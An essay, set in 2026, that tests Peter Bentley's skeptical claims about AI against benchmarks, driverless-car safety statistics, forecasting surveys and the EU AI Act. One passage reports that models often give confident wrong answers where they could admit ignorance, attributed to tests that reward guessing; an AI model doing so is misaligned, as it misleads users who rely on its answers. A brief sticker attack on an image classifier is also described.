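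Specialists were divided in those years, and a year after Bentley's essay his position still had respectable support. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always won in seventy years of AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, reporting that the idea of designing specialised structures had been "much more in vogue" at a recent workshop on deep learning.

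Since then the field has moved a long way towards Sutton's view. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers first replaced handmade methods for each kind of data with neural networks, then many of those networks with transformers. In 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handled text, images and speech in one network. The general models of 2026 also write most kinds of software.

As Bentley worried, neural networks tend to lose old abilities when developers train them only on a new task. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly avoid it by mixing many kinds of material into the same training, so they don't have to fit each new ability in as a separate part.

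### The six tasks in 2026

Bentley wrote that no existing AI could use the same method for all six of his tasks. Whether one method can learn all six is a separate question from whether one trained model can do them all, because the method might produce a different model for each task.

Processing speech was the easiest of the six, and general models now do it well. OpenAI's Whisper, a transformer from 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings and can transcribe dozens of languages. GPT-4o could process speech and reply aloud without a separate speech recogniser. Many products still use small specialised recognisers because they are cheap and can run on a phone.

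Specialised systems still do the driving in self-driving cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, using its own sensors, maps and software. But in 2024 Waymo's researchers adapted Gemini, Google's general model, to plan a car's path from camera images and write the path out as text. That research model could take in only a few images at a time and could not use the laser sensors on Waymo's cars.

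The first programs to succeed at complex video games after 2018 had each trained on one game. A general model can now succeed without such training. Anthropic's June 2026 model announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5 finishing Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Earlier Claude models had needed elaborate helper software to play Pokémon. Finishing the game does not require quick reactions, though, because it waits for the player's input.

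Bentley's example of running down a crowded street requires quick reactions and a body. Engineers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach legged robots to walk and run in a simulator, where a robot can fall millions of times without breaking, and then transfer what it learns to the real machine. In April 2025 a humanoid robot completed a half marathon in Beijing, although the winning robot's handlers ran beside it and changed its batteries. Bentley's complaint that robots can barely walk is therefore out of date. But barriers separated the robots from the human runners, so the race did not test whether a robot can run through a crowd, which is the hard part of his example.

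Robots can now do part of the work of washing dishes. In September 2025 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. It used the neural network design that Figure had already used for folding towels and sorting parcels, with new training data but no new algorithm. Earlier that year another company, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot tidying kitchens it had never seen before, including putting dishes in the sink. Its network began as a model trained on pictures and text. These robots are slower than people and still make mistakes, and scrubbing a greasy pan is harder than moving it.

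The last task in the Spanish edition by Bentley and colleagues is to plan a strategy for attracting investment to a company. Language models do this sort of work routinely. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its latest general model, describes the model doing financial research and forecasting and building reports that could take a week of effort. A plan's quality depends on how investors respond, which is harder to measure than whether a robot has dropped a plate.

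A general model can therefore handle speech, some complex games and business planning. Driving, running and washing up still mostly depend on systems trained for a particular machine. No developer appears to have shown one trained model doing all six tasks well, so Bentley's sentence is still true of single systems.

It is much less true of methods. Transformers are now used in all six areas, though alongside other techniques, and developers train them in broadly similar ways. In 2022 DeepMind built a single network, Gato, that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption pictures, hold conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato was mediocre at many of its 604 tasks, but Bentley's argument gives no reason to expect it to work at all.

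### Measuring breadth

A list of familiar tasks is a limited test of generality, because developers can prepare for each one. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, tests whether an AI can cope with something new. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. According to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs the test, people find the games easy and even fun, but AI still found them hard in mid-2026.

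That changed within a few months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The July score comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its context window. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

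Bentley could argue that these results partly support his law, since the model was the same in both runs and a better arrangement of its memory added 37 percentage points. However, the arrangement was not designed for any particular game and helped across the whole set, so it is a general structure of the kind he thought impossible.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as architectural drawings and animations. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on its high-effort setting, about twice the score of its nearest rivals in the same table.

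Nobody wrote a new algorithm for each of those projects, so the rise is strong evidence against the idea that every new challenge needs its own. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer. For robots, Anthropic reports a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, up from 27.6% for the previous version of Fable. That test takes place in simulation, so it doesn't show how well a robot would handle real objects such as wet plates.

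An AI model can still do well on one test and badly on another that looks similar. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on those puzzles in November and 2.55% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

Bentley was also right that computing power is not enough on its own. The transformer was a new structure, and the OpenAI team that measured the scaling laws found that it made better use of long texts than the older networks they compared it with. However, Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each step of its output, so it cannot carry out many simple procedures that need more. Reasoning models ease that limit by writing out many intermediate steps, and they needed a new kind of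 training to do this well.

A lack of data can be the main constraint. Robot companies have far fewer recordings of hands at work than language developers have text, which helps to explain why software could write company reports before robots could wash dishes. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), from a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, gives the example of predicting which heart-lung transplants will succeed. Surgeons had performed only a few hundred of them worldwide, so a developer would have few cases to learn from, however much computing power was available.

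## Third claim: testing keeps progress slow

Bentley uses his third law, that intelligence requires comprehensive testing, to explain why AI improves more slowly than computers do. Even a tiny change to a complex design may destroy abilities it already has, and no mathematics can predict when this will happen. Developers must therefore test each new design on everything it should be able to do, which Bentley says takes more of their time than any other part of the work.

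He uses the example of an AI that sorts objects into two classes to show how quickly this work can grow. If the AI goes by colour alone and recognises ten colours, there are ten kinds of object. If it also distinguishes ten shades, there are a hundred. With a hundred features of ten values each, there are 10^100. Bentley then asks readers to imagine that the AI is driving their car and that the two classes are road and obstacle.

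If developers had to test every case, faster computers would hardly help. Computing speed that doubles every eighteen months rises tenfold in about five years, so five years of hardware progress would let developers test one more feature in the same time. Bentley compares making an intelligent system more intelligent to accelerating near the speed of light. He concludes that testing may ultimately limit how intelligent a reliable AI can be.

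### What a sample of tests can show

Häggström replies in his review that every engineering project relies on partial testing. He challenges Bentley to calculate how many cases a complete test of Word would have required Microsoft to check. A hundred characters typed with only ten keys can produce 10^100 different documents, far too many to test, yet people rely on Word.

Bentley's rule also requires less testing than his arithmetic suggests. In the English original he asks for tests on "all likely permutations of the problem", although the Spanish edition by Bentley and colleagues has "possible" instead of "likely". The figure of 10^100 counts possible cases, and most random combinations of a hundred features would not describe any object a car will ever encounter.

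A developer can estimate how often a system fails without listing every case it could meet. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of the cases it meets in use, and the developer tests it on n cases drawn independently from that use. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. So about 3/p trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, however many inputs are possible. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials. If the system fails once, the developer needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

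Evolution, whose testing Bentley admires, also tests brains in only a sample of situations. He describes it as trying out countless brains in every possible situation over billions of years, but most people can learn to join a motorway, which none of our distant ancestors had to do.

However, sampling has limits, and some of them support Bentley's claim. If a failure could kill thousands of people, even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high, and showing that the rate is lower would take three billion trials. The result also holds only for the version tested and for conditions like those of the test. Bentley rightly says that an AI that keeps learning or receives an update has to be tested again, much as a pilot has to requalify.

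Deliberate attacks are a different problem, because attackers do not choose cases at random. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on it. A system that fails once in a million ordinary cases may fail every time against an attacker who has found an input that fools it.

### Driverless cars

Bentley's best example is driverless cars. He pointed out that Google had been testing them for years and that they had covered 2.8 million kilometres (about 1.7 million miles) by June 2016. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

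In the United States there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That was about 160 times the distance Google's cars had covered. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test those rates.

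This version of the third law is sounder than Bentley's. As cars become safer, proving their safety takes longer because there are fewer failures to count. But the testing required grows in proportion to the car's safety, not tenfold with every feature the car can see, so a car that is ten times as safe needs ten times as many miles.

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after the project began. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

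Waymo has a stake in these figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers first removed scrapes that no human driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars then had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin they had 4% more crashes, though the sample there was small. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that driverless cars were rarely the main contributor to their crashes.

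Deaths remain harder to assess. At the average American rate, people driving 271 million miles would cause about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's driving is also easier than human driving in general, since its cars keep to city roads mapped in advance.

Some of the driverless-car industry's worst failures came from combinations of events that nobody had prepared for, as Bentley would have expected. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, but its software misidentified what had happened and pulled the car over, dragging the pedestrian about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. In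 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Cars that run the same software can fail at the same time, so the miles they drive are not fully independent trials.

Still, driverless cars did arrive, and faster computers made some of the testing cheaper. By 2019 Waymo had driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation, where engineers can repeat a rare event thousands of times with small variations. Bentley treats testing as something that slows progress even as computing power grows, but more computing power also allows more testing when simulations are realistic enough.

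How long testing delays a technology also depends on how safe people want it to be before they use it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* models a scenario in which the United States allows driverless cars in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer, and by 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. The result depends on that assumed improvement, but it shows that insisting on more tests can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

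### Useful but unreliable

Developers of language models have mostly not waited to test them fully before release. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 after testing it on a tiny fraction of the conversations people might have with it, and warned users that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. It attracted an enormous number of users within months. Bentley was right that an AI's abilities might not be trustworthy without full testing. But an untrustworthy AI can still be intelligent, and people may find it useful when they can check its answers or when mistakes do little harm.

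Models still give wrong answers when they could admit that they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so its figures are not overall error rates. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

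The gap between 59% and 4% more probably reflects how developers train their models than the number of possible questions, which is the same for every model. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests encourage guessing, because they give a mark for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete support Bentley better. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, managed tasks of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, managed about five hours, and its successor in February 2026 managed more than ten, though METR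 had too few long tasks to measure this precisely. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. It was about fifteen minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and half an hour for Opus 4.5. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon only doubled. Reliability did lag behind ability, as the third law suggests it should. But both improved within nine months, so testing does not seem to have slowed progress to a crawl.

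### The survey Bentley dismissed

Bentley was confident that AI progress would stay slow, so he rejected the forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. Bentley compared this estimate with a failed forecast that Claude Shannon made for a television programme in 1961, and predicted that the survey's estimate would prove just as inaccurate.

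The comparison is weak because Shannon was one man describing what he expected in ten or fifteen years, while Grace and colleagues collected probabilities from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Bentley wanted the public to hear from people who build AI, as these researchers do. About a fifth of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

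A better reason to doubt the survey is that similar questions got very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. Other respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within about 120 years. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

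In the 2022 round, the even-odds date for the first question was about 2060, much as it had been in 2016. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and followed ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

Bentley was right that experts forecast badly, but their mistakes went in both directions. Experts surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as quickly and as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too optimistic. They did not expect AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition, until about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90.

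This makes Yudkowsky's argument that developers would struggle even shortly before a breakthrough, which Häggström used against Bentley in 2017, look stronger. Researchers worked just as hard on language models in 2019, a year before GPT-3. In an older example, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

However, the argument does not show that a breakthrough is near. Most people who say that a technology is decades away are not proved wrong within two years. In October 2017 Häggström asked in print what evidence there was that superhuman AI would not arrive within the next few years. Nine years later, no AI clearly surpasses people across the full range of abilities, so the researchers who thought it was not imminent were right about those years, whether or not their reasons were sound.

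### Investment and the winter that Bentley feared

Bentley also expected the hype to end as it had before. Governments cut AI funding in the 1970s after researchers failed to keep early promises, and companies did the same in the late 1980s when expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) proved expensive to maintain.

Private investment in AI fell briefly in 2022, by about a quarter, according to Stanford's AI Index. Driverless cars came closer to a winter. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI that year, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxis two years later. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investment in AI grew to the highest level in the field's history. In early 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion between them that year, mostly on data centres and equipment for AI.

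A crash is still possible, since spending on this scale needs very large revenues to justify it. But a crash now would not support Bentley's account very well. He expected investors to leave because AI failed to do what was claimed, but for eight years it has improved enough to keep attracting them.

### Certifying each use

Bentley bases his advice to legislators on the third law. If an AI is reliable only for the tasks it has been tested on, he argues, governments should certify each safety-critical use separately. He adds in a footnote that people need training too, because a driver who has stopped paying attention may be unable to take over when the car reaches its limits. That was a good warning, as IIHS still reports that supervising partly automated cars is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much.

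The European Union has done much of what he asked for. In 2022 the European Commission adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The rules require driving tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety procedures, and reports on how the vehicles perform in service. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends similar requirements, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, to "high-risk" uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. It leaves most regulation of cars to vehicle law.

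The Act departs from Bentley's advice in how it treats general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with particular uses, but the Parliament and the member states added rules for the models themselves as ChatGPT and its rivals spread. A company can build thousands of products on one model, and a flaw in the model may appear in all of them, so certifying each product separately would repeat a lot of work and could still miss the cause.

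The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control over a model among the risks to assess, a subject Bentley had wanted legislators to leave to films.

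The EU has applied the two sets of rules at different speeds. Bans on certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, took effect in February 2025. The obligations for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws.

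Bentley feared that superintelligence would distract legislators. The part of the Act closest to his advice is running late, but mostly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready and businesses had lobbied for more time. Writing a good test for a recruitment program or a medical device is slow work, which is consistent with Bentley's claim that testing keeps progress slow.

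In the United States, companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but not how many miles the cars have driven. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because, unlike its competitors, Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.
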